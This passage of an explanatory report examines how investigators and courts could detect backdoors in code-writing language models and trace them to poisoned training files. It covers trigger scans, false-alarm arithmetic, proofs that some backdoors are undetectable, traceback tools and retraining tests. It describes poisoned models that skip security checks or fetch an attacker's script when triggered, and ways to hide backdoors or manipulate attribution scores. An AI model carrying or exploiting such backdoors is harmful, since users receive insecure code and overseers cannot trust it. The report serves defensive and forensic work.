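Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, dealt with this by first training a clean model to imitate the suspect. They gave both models thousands of everyday prompts and adjusted the clean one until its internal activity matched. Everyday prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the harmless changes without learning the hidden behaviour. The investigator then tries new prompts and, for each prompt x, adds up the remaining differences across the layers l:

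s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(imitation, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

where h_l is the activity at layer l. A large s(x) means that the suspect is doing something with this prompt that the imitation never learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. Prompts that contained the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, on a version of the score that compares directions instead of distances. A real investigator wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores of similar prompts matter more. One model would quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, even though those prompts did not set off the backdoor.

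This works when the trigger has a meaning, because a broad set of prompts will probably include something close to it, but nothing is close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters. When the clean model came from a different family, the ten highest-scoring groups contained few or none of the relevant ones. The method also only ranks groups for a person to interpret, so an expert would have no false-alarm rate to give a judge.

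Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model's outputs would reveal its poison in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested only one backdoor and did not run the whole scanner. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in countless ways, while Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work focuses on fixed phrases. Still, the outputs revealed almost nothing even though about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, a far higher share than in the incident.

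### Starting from the input that failed

The scans described so far assume that the investigator knows nothing about the trigger. After an incident, the client may have the exact prompt that led to the faulty line, if the programmer's software kept a log. Any trigger must be in that prompt. A prompt of 500 tokens contains about 125,000 unbroken stretches of text, which a computer can search easily.

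The investigator can delete or replace one part of the prompt at a time, run the assistant many times on each version, and record how often it skips the certificate check. Suppose it skips the check in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 5% after one comment is removed. The comment clearly affects the behavior, but it may not be a planted trigger, because a comment such as "local testing only" could lead a clean model to skip the check too. The investigator should repeat the experiment on the base model and on a clean model trained on similar code. If only the vendor's model reacts, and it reacts to words that have no normal connection with certificates, the case for a backdoor is much stronger.

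The experiment may not reveal the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can often activate the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. An expert might therefore find several overlapping phrases that work, and should not tell a court that any one of them is what the poisoner wrote.

One logged prompt is also only one example, and the rule behind it may be more complicated. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied how many examples it takes to work out the full rule. In one experiment, each backdoor fired only if the prompt contained every string in a set. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion tool to suggest inputs, ran the poisoned model to see which ones set it off, and trained a second model to predict the result. When the rule involved one or two strings,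 this method needed no more examples than learning from perfect information about the rule. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even after 10,000 examples.

The client is in a much weaker position if it has the faulty line but no record of the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers from the bad behaviour alone. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A log of prompts may therefore help a future claimant more than a scanner would.

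Once investigators know the trigger, they can study what it does inside the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. They found internal features that distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. Only features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, gave useful control. Switching off a selected set of those reduced the switch to French by up to 79 percentage points. An expert who shows that a trigger-detecting feature was active when the assistant wrote the faulty line has shown that the model recognised the trigger, but would need a separate test to find out whether this affected the line.

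### How much does a positive scan prove?

A scanner that finds 87.8% of poisoned models can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, s the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The probability of a backdoor after a positive scan is

P(backdoor | positive) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose that f, the scanner's false positive rate, is 5% and that 1% of models have a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, the scanner would correctly flag about 88 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 without. Only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. If half of all models had one, that figure would be about 95%.

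| Probability of a backdoor before the scan | If the false-alarm rate is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 91% | 66% | 33% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 81% |

In a dispute, the starting probability of a backdoor has to come from evidence other than the scan. It should be low for a company that scans every model it downloads, but it can be higher for an investigator who has already found 20 suspicious files in the training data. The faulty line itself raises it little, since clean models write the same thing. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the starting probability must be above about 5.4% for a positive scan to make a backdoor more likely than not.

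Nobody knows the real false-alarm rate, and 13 clean models are far too few to measure it. If the rate were 5%, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 models (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no false alarms among 13 models is compatible with any rate up to about 21%, and finding none among Khilar's six clean models is compatible with any rate up to about 39%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

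The 13 models also may not represent the kind a court would ask about. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the models' scores on the test for fixed messages, but the vendor's model would need the test for insecure code. A version of Meta's Llama 2 that nobody had poisoned also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

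If the scanner returns a candidate phrase rather than only a yes or no, an expert can reduce the problem of false alarms by testing the phrase. The expert can run the vendor's model on a thousand coding tasks with the phrase and a thousand without it. A large difference would establish that the model behaves differently when the phrase is present, and the scanner's false-alarm rate would then matter much less.

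### Does a backdoor prove intent?

Even a confirmed trigger may be an accident. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that look like backdoors but come from misleading patterns in ordinary training data. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows in fields may come to rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. They conclude that natural Trojans make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from one that someone has attacked.

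Source code has plenty of shortcuts like this. Programmers who turn off certificate checks often write a comment nearby to say that the code is for testing or that the server has a self-signed certificate. A model could learn this association from thousands of legitimate files. A scanner could then find the comment, and the expert could confirm that it works as a trigger, even though nobody poisoned the training data.

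Work on image classifiers suggests that this kind of weakness may be very common. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that every trained network contains internal directions that an attacker could use as a backdoor, because a network has to separate one category from another to work. In their experiments, an attacker strengthened an existing direction. They studied only image models, so the finding may not carry over to a coding assistant. If it does, an expert who finds a usable weakness will need other evidence that a person put it there.

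Comparing a suspect model with a clean one also can't prove that someone planted a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, with its base version, and politically sensitive questions about China produced the largest difference of any group. The same comparison on a Llama model showed no such pattern. This suggests that the difference came from Qwen's post-training, but the researchers say that such a comparison can't distinguish deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of post-training.

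The details of a backdoor can be better evidence of intent than its existence. A phrase with no ordinary connection to certificates is hard to explain as a habit the model picked up from honest programmers. An output that serves one person's interests, like the command in Hu and colleagues' experiments that fetched an attacker's script, is also hard to explain this way. In the incident, the output is an everyday mistake, so the evidence of intent depends almost entirely on how strange the comment is. If programmers would normally write something like it next to a disabled check, the scan will be weak evidence that anyone planted the backdoor.

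Proof that someone planted a backdoor doesn't prove that they meant to cause harm, because some people plant backdoors for harmless reasons. The models that Antoun and colleagues examined came with language-switching triggers built in for research. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) suggests that a developer could use a secret backdoor to prove ownership of a model.

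A scan also can't identify who was responsible, but it can narrow down when the backdoor arrived. If the investigator finds a trigger phrase that works on the vendor's model but has no effect on the base model, the behaviour probably entered during fine-tuning. That would make the base model's developer a less likely source and give the investigator reason to examine the vendor's files, but it would not show whether the unknown contributor or a dishonest employee of the vendor planted the backdoor.

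### Does a negative scan clear the model?

The vendor might scan its own model, find nothing and offer the result as proof that the model wasn't poisoned. If the probability of a backdoor was 50% before the scan, and the scanner detects 87.8% of backdoors with a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers that probability to about 11%. This is useful evidence for the vendor, but the calculation holds only if the scanner detects this kind of backdoor as well as it detected the kind its makers tested. A backdoor with a flexible trigger, planted with very little poison, could be much harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result from their method does not prove that there is no backdoor.

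No practical scan can detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations. In one, the black-box case, an examiner can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. A dishonest trainer can then plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal, provided there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, this case corresponds to a company with no machine-learning experts that hands over its data and only tests the model it gets back. The client in the incident can examine the assistant only in this way.

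In the white-box case, the examiner has the complete model and all the training data. Even then, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one for certain networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. Inspecting the data would reveal nothing, because the dishonest trainer uses it exactly as supplied and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that one of two mathematical problems, Continuous Learning With Errors or sparse PCA, has no efficient solution.

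Bogdanov and colleagues strengthened the white-box result and extended it to deep networks. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner detect them. They prove that the full range of models honest training could produce differs from the range dishonest training could produce by at most a small amount, ε. If a coin toss decided which source an examiner's model came from, the best possible test would identify the source correctly with a probability of at most (1 + ε)/2, which is 51% when ε is 0.02.

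The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor only lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. That could help someone deceive an image-recognition system, but the theorem does not show that anyone could hide a rule for writing insecure code this way.

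Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used a powerful form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, to show that no efficient defence against backdoors exists for a very broad class of functions. Eggen and colleagues built backdoors into modern image classifiers that survived five common defences. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody could detect these backdoors.

Most of these guarantees depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are too hard for a computer, and a guarantee would no longer hold if someone found an efficient solution to the problem behind it. Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectability result would still hold, because it compares two ranges of models and doesn't depend on any problem being hard. They need such an assumption, about mathematical structures called lattices, only to show that nobody else can find the deceptive inputs.

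In all these proofs, the attacker controls the training process or writes the model's weights directly. The contributor in the incident could only add files to a public website. Kaneko argues that this makes a fundamental difference. A poisoner needs the model to learn a rule that separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and can teach that rule only through examples. Anyone else with a similar set of examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. In symbols, if Train(S) is the model that results from a set S of labelled examples, and B checks whether the backdoor fires, then

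h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that recognises the trigger, and it is as accurate as the backdoor. So if the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it. If poisoning can install it, an investigator with access to the model can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the secret rule depended on a single position in a list of numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoor followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a second model used to reconstruct the rule reached 85% to 93%. In another experiment, the rule mixed all the numbers in a way that is very hard to learn. Both the poisoned models and the models used to reconstruct the rule memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

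This helps an investigator, within limits. The proof covers poisoners who influence training only by choosing which examples to pair with the bad output. It does not cover one who optimises the wording of each example against a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that does this to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to uncover. The proof also assumes that the investigator already has a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. It is about reconstructing a rule from such a set, and does not guarantee that any scan will discover that a backdoor exists. The client has at most one input that might contain the trigger, and needs access to the vendor's model to find more.

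## Can a failure be traced to particular training records?

In traceback, an investigator takes one bad output, the model that produced it and the model's training data, and searches the data for the records responsible. In the incident, that means tracing the missing certificate check to some of the vendor's 80,000 files, which requires the vendor's help.

The investigator cannot test every set of 20 files, because there are about 5 × 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 20 from 80,000. Removing files one at a time doesn't help much either, because the poisoned files act together, and a model trained without one of them has still learned from the other nineteen.

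Researchers mostly evaluate traceback tools on precision, the share of flagged records that are poison, and recall, the share of the poison that the tool flags. A tool with low recall leaves poison in the dataset, and one with low precision wrongly flags innocent people's files.

### Discarding the innocent records

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built the first system of this kind, for programs that classify images or detect malware. It works by elimination:

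1. For each training record, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that record.
2. Sort the records into two clusters according to those changes. Poisoned records tend to end up together, because they all push the model the same way.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster and give it the failed input again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answer as before, discard that cluster as innocent.
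5. Repeat with the remaining records until there is nothing left to discard.

In symbols, the system discards a cluster D₁ if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

where x is the failed input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after it has unlearned D₁. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in y. In one image test, the loss averaged 0.09 at the start, 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

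The third step is to change the model and check whether the failure goes away. This is a rough version of the but-for test, so the method does more than search for suspicious records.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Shan and colleagues also tested the system on failures not caused by poisoning, including 100 ordinary mistakes for each of five datasets, and it classified none of those mistakes as poisoning. A court would want this kind of evidence, but the two newer systems described below have not been tested this way.

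The results do not carry over well to the incident. In the backdoor tests on images, poison made up 10% of the training data, compared with 0.025% of the vendor's data. Even for classifiers, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker performance when the training data are unbalanced. When Gao and colleagues tried the system on code models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They explain that poisoned code is meant to look ordinary, so it doesn't form a separate cluster.

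### Ranking records by similarity

A language model has far more parameters than those classifiers, and each record's effect is spread thinly across them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces representation gradient tracing, which avoids this problem by using the model's internal activity instead of its parameters.

For each training example, the method takes two measurements at one layer of the model. The first is the activity at the last token of the prompt, which serves as a summary of the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which is the direction in which the activity would have to move to make that response more likely. Together they form a signature, h. The method calculates the same signature for the failure and gives every training record a score:

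score = cos(h(record), h(failure))

The score is 1 if the two signatures point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The records with the highest scores are suspected of causing the failure.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction examples, 250 (5%) of them poisoned. When they ranked the examples with a newer method, at least 99.7% of the top 250 were poisoned. The older methods they tested included influence functions, which estimate a record's effect without retraining the model. Under those methods, only 4% to 8% of the top 250 were poisoned, about what random guessing would give.

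This test was fairly easy because all the poisoned prompts began with the same two letters, and the poisoned responses printed in the paper contain the same insult. The method only ranks records, so it would put some at the top even if the dataset were clean. An investigator who didn't know that there were 250 poisoned records would not know where in the ranking to stop.

### Matching the insecure code

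CodeTracer, the tool that Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, comes closest to what the vendor would need. It has three steps:

1. Give a language model the programmer's prompt and the insecure code. The language model writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the weakness, the ways in which someone might disguise it and the code that contains it.
2. Split every training file into functions and convert each function, along with the insecure code, into a list of numbers that represents its content. Keep the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
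3. Show the language model each of those files with the fingerprint, and ask whether the file expresses the same unsafe behaviour. Flag every file that gets a yes.

The second step scores a file d against the insecure code c by its best-matching function:

H(c, d) = maxᵢ sim(f(c), f(dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the file's i-th function, f converts code into numbers and sim is cosine similarity. Taking the maximum means that a poisoned function still stands out in a long and otherwise harmless file. A trace takes about 47 seconds and costs $0.33.

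Gao and colleagues compared CodeTracer with ten other methods. The table shows some of the results for code that skips certificate checks, across eight attacks. Context-Cite and RAGOrigin are tools for tracing a model's answer to the documents the model was given. All-at-Once puts all the candidate files into one prompt and asks a language model which are responsible.

| Method | Poisoned files missed | Clean files wrongly flagged, out of 80,000 | False-positive rate |
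|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer | 0–2% | 25–72 | 0.03–0.09% |
| Poison Forensics | 65–86% | 68–197 | 0.09–0.25% |
| RAGOrigin | 69–94% | 66–107 | 0.08–0.13% |
| Context-Cite | 69–99% | 37–85 | 0.05–0.11% |
| All-at-Once | 92–100% | 9–29 | 0.01–0.04% |

CodeTracer finds far more of the poison than the others, although most of them were designed for a different task. It uses only the training files and the failure report, and never examines the model that wrote the code. It would therefore return the same files if the vendor had never trained on them, or if the programmer had written the insecure line and blamed the assistant. A CodeTracer result is evidence of presence, the first of the five findings, but cannot establish exposure or specific causation without other evidence.

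### How many innocent files would be on the list?

A false-positive rate below a tenth of one percent sounds negligible, but it applies to 80,000 files, and only 20 are poisoned.

| False-positive rate | Clean files flagged | Share of flagged files that are poison, if the tool finds all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 40 | 33% |
| 0.025% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 71% |

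For the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files, the certificate results imply that only 22% to 44% of the files CodeTracer flagged were poison. The share was also below half for the other two kinds of insecure code. A contributor with one file on the list and no other evidence against them is probably innocent. A flagged file would be more likely than not to be poison only if the false-positive rate were below 0.025%.

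Poison Forensics had high precision in its original tests largely because so much of the data was poisoned. In one image test, about 5,000 of 50,000 records were poisoned, and it achieved 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall. It wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean records, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.055%. At the same false-positive rate and recall, a search for 20 poisoned files among 80,000 would wrongly flag about 44 clean ones, and precision would fall to about 31%.

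Grouping the flagged files by contributor can strengthen the evidence. If the tool flagged 60 files and 20 came from one account, chance would be an unlikely explanation. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who wrote 100 of the vendor's files should have only 0.05 of them wrongly flagged on average. But the tool's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so a programmer who habitually switches off certificate checks could have many files flagged without having poisoned any. And if the 20 poisoned files came from 20 different accounts, grouping by contributor would show no pattern.

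These experiments also count any file the researchers didn't plant as "innocent". Gao and colleagues do not describe what the wrongly flagged files contained, but many of them probably did skip a certificate check, since CodeTracer flags files for showing the same unsafe behaviour. In the incident, CodeTracer would therefore list the suspected poison together with the careless code that could also explain the line, and the list would not show which was responsible.

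### Is a matching file a cause?

The best evidence that CodeTracer finds causes is a removal test by Gao and colleagues, in which removing the files it flagged nearly disabled the backdoors. In the certificate tests, removing the files flagged by Poison Forensics left the backdoors with a success rate of 23% to 73%. Because CodeTracer's removal test took out every flagged file, including clean ones, it shows that the flagged set contained files the backdoors depended on, but not that any particular file mattered.

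Li and colleagues did not run a removal test. They claim to find the samples that "causally influence" the model, but their score measures similarity, and their experiments check only whether the planted records rank highest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check from one that tests whether a method can predict what a model would do after retraining on different data. The second kind is much closer to the question a court asks. High similarity was a good guide to the cause in Li and colleagues' experiments because they had already made sure that poison was the cause.

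An investigator has no such assurance. Gao and colleagues state three assumptions, and each could be false in the incident:

- **A backdoor caused the failure.** This is what the client is trying to prove, so an expert who assumes it has assumed the conclusion.
- **Users report failures honestly.** Someone could invent a failure that resembles a rival's code, and the trace would lead to the rival. Shan and colleagues warn of the same risk. Both teams recommend that a person review the result.
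- **The base model is clean.** If the vendor inherited a backdoor like the ones Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, CodeTracer would still search the vendor's own files and flag whichever ones resembled the line.

Similarity can also miss the real cause, because harmful training data don't always look like the harm. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after being trained to write insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones with the gradients of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher in this comparison than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

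Those scores would be of little use for finding 20 poisoned files among 80,000. If they worked equally well there, a typical poisoned file would rank behind about 10,800 clean files at the Mistral rate and about 31,700 at the Qwen rate.

Other studies of poison that doesn't resemble its effect have had similarly mixed results. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that three gradient-based methods could identify the responsible data in some settings but not reliably. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that even a language model told exactly how the attack worked could not consistently remove such poison.

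The incident is an easier case than these, because a file that teaches a model to skip certificate checks will usually contain code that skips one. Searching for training records similar to the faulty code is therefore a reasonable way to find suspect ones. It would be much less useful if the client had complained that the assistant favoured one supplier's products.

### Can someone mislead the trace?

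Shan and colleagues tested their system against attackers who knew how it worked and could see all the training data. The attackers' countermeasures usually weakened the attack more than the tracing. In one test, the tracing's precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. When the attackers could poison up to half of the data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

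CodeTracer also worked against two attacks designed to evade it, missing 5% of the poisoned files in one and 2% in the other. These tests covered only one kind of insecure code, which did not involve certificates. In both studies, the people who built the system also designed the attacks on it, so an outsider might find a more effective attack.

The person running the trace may also have a reason to influence the result. In the incident, the vendor runs it, and might rather blame an anonymous contributor than its own careless choice of training data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that whoever calculates influence scores can covertly train a model with the same test accuracy but different scores for chosen records. A court that receives only the scores, or only the vendor's word about which model it used, would have difficulty noticing the manipulation.

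Data suppliers can distort these scores too. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied schemes that pay people according to how much their data contribute to a model, and found that manipulated data could raise the payments by 185% to 643%. These schemes use measurements similar to those a criminal investigation would use. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely consider participants who manipulate the scores.

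### Does tracing work on pretraining data?

None of these three systems has been tested on the pretraining data of a current frontier model. Li and colleagues ran their method on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 5,000 training examples, and they say applying it to trillions of tokens would be a substantial engineering challenge. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on 8 million clean files, and it missed no more than 2% of the poison. They report a false-positive rate of 0.00 in that test, but a single search can flag at most 500 files, so the rate would be only about 0.006%, and still round to 0.00, even if every flagged file were clean.

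Computing power may soon stop being the main obstacle. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradient signatures for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. To save time, they used a small model of 600 million parameters and only its last four blocks of layers. At that speed, a pretraining set of 10 billion documents would take about 15 months on the same eight chips, or about 11 hours on 8,000 of them. Longer documents or a larger model would take more time, but a large developer could afford it.

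False positives would be harder to deal with. At a rate of 0.05%, a search of 10 billion documents would wrongly flag 5 million clean ones. If an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a tool that found all of them could wrongly flag at most 250 clean documents, or one in 40 million, before most of its flags were wrong. No published test of these systems comes close to demonstrating a rate that low.

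A developer can make tracing easier by preparing for it. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to link its own behaviour to the data sources it learned from. This narrows the search to a source, which may still contain many records. The method can help trace the line in the incident only if the base model's developer built it into the training.

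## Would the failure have happened without those records?

An investigator who has a list of suspect files can retrain the model without them, which is the closest anyone can come to running the but-for test as an experiment. In the incident, the vendor would fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the other 79,980 files, give it the programmer's prompt and see whether it still skips the certificate check.

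A single answer would not settle the question, because chance affects both training and the reply. Training software shuffles the files, and a different order produces a slightly different model. Most assistants also choose each token partly at random, so the same model can skip the check on one run and include it on the next. The experiment therefore has to compare how often models skip the check when trained with the suspect files (p₁) and without them (p₀).

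### Retraining the model

A fair version of the experiment might look like this:

1. Fine-tune 20 models on all 80,000 files, each with a different random seed, which is a number that fixes the order of the files and other chance choices.
2. Fine-tune 20 more with the same seeds but without the suspect files.
3. Fine-tune another 20 with the same seeds, leaving out 20 harmless files of similar length instead.
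4. Give all 60 models the programmer's prompt several hundred times, with the assistant's original settings, and count how often each one skips the check.

The models from step 3 show how much the rate changes when any 20 files are missing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find out which sentences teach grammar to small language models. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed 60,000 sentences that seemed to help a model learn the pattern without being examples of it. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. They retrained each model from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones did, for every pattern and all five starting models, by a median of about 12 percentage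 points.

Comparing one model trained with the files and one trained without them would prove little. Suppose the average failure rate is 30% with the files and 18% without, and individual models typically vary by 10 points around those averages. The gap between any two models would then vary by about 14 points by chance, which is more than the 12-point effect. With five models of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −3 to 27 points, so the files might have had no effect. With 20 of each, it would run from about 6 to 18. Testing each model on the prompt more times would not remove the need to train more models, because all of a model's answers depend on the same training run.

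*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, shows how results from a single random seed can mislead. With one seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the team added training data, and the extra data seemed to be the reason. When the team repeated the training with three new seeds, the average error stayed at about 0.04 regardless of the amount of data.

The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance due to the random seed with the variance due to the choice of training data. The variance due to the seed was 3.43 times as large as the variance due to the data for a small image classifier, 0.39 times as large for GPT-2, an early language model, and 0.19 times as large for BERT, an older model that classifies text.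 Those ratios are for random selections of ordinary data. A strong backdoor could have a much clearer effect, in which case fewer runs would be enough to detect it.

### What retraining costs

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the vendor's model has 7 billion parameters and trains on 80,000 files of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, one run takes about seven hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, all 60 runs would cost about $1,000. The vendor and the client could both easily afford that, but the client would need the files and the settings to do the runs.

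Repeating the experiment on a large pretrained model would be too expensive for almost any dispute. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 8 million chip-hours and costs roughly $21 million. Sixty runs would cost about $1.25 billion, and the developer would also have to repeat the post-training after each run.

A developer that saved a checkpoint from just before the poison entered the data could repeat only the training after that point. It could also run the experiment on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the original model, since the same poison worked much better on larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

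Another option is unlearning, or training the existing model further to remove the effect of the suspect records. *GUDA* (2026) does this for image generators to estimate how they would behave if a whole group of training images had been absent. According to the paper, its "counterfactual" compares models trained with and without a group, and is not a causal claim about an individual case. The same limit applies to full retraining.

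### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how removing a record would change a model, using only the model and its training data.

The gradient of a record, g, is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the model's error on that record. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all N records sum to zero, so no small change to the parameters would reduce the total error.

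If someone removes record k, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the parameters have to shift until they do. The size of the shift depends on the curvature, H, which describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters move:

shift ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · gₖ

Finally, the investigator multiplies this shift by the gradient of whatever output is in dispute, f, such as the log-probability of the insecure line:

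change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · gₖ

Suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, so its parameter ends at 4. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would shift the parameter by −6/4, or −1.5, to 2.5. The true average of the remaining numbers is 2. The predicted shift is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four records when only three remain.

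Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct this in *Rescaled Influence Functions* by using the curvature that remains after the record is removed. In the example, the shift becomes −6/3, or −2, which is exactly right. They tested the correction on simple classifiers for images, sounds and text, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the records. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version came close to the results of retraining.

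They also tested poisoning by adding a wrongly labelled image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training data and estimating how removing it would change the classifier's answer for that image. The rescaled estimates were again much more accurate. But the classifiers were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than a coding assistant, and each test had only one poisoned record.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

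*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size nobody can calculate the curvature exactly, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, where the curvature is positive in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate those assumptions.

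In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data that included harmful examples, which made it comply with most harmful requests. They then checked whether the training record with the highest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods were right at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, which is worse than the 8% expected from guessing. Comparing the model's internal activity, as in the team's later tracing method, was right 97.7% of the time. They attribute the influence methods' failures to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may stop before reaching a minimum and, above all, the fact that a large change in parameters need not produce a large change in behaviour.

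More recent results are better, although they concern ordinary data. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to choose which sentences to remove, and retraining confirmed that those sentences mattered more than random ones. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one with and one without the sentences that showed a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The records that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

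An expert could therefore use influence scores to choose which files to leave out of a retraining experiment, but the scores would be weak evidence against the contributor of any one file. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which introduces a related method, warns that these estimates "should not be treated as definitive evidence about individual examples", especially where the consequences are serious. A defence lawyer could cite that warning when cross-examining the expert.

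### Reconstructing one training run

Most of these methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, but a court wants to know about the particular model that wrote the line. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) addresses this by fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice. It works backwards through the training run to calculate how a small change in the weight of each record would have altered the final output.

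The tests removed a random 1% of the training data and compared the method's predictions with the results of real retraining. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed. The method requires "smooth" training, in which small changes to the data have steady effects, so some training procedures need adjusting first.

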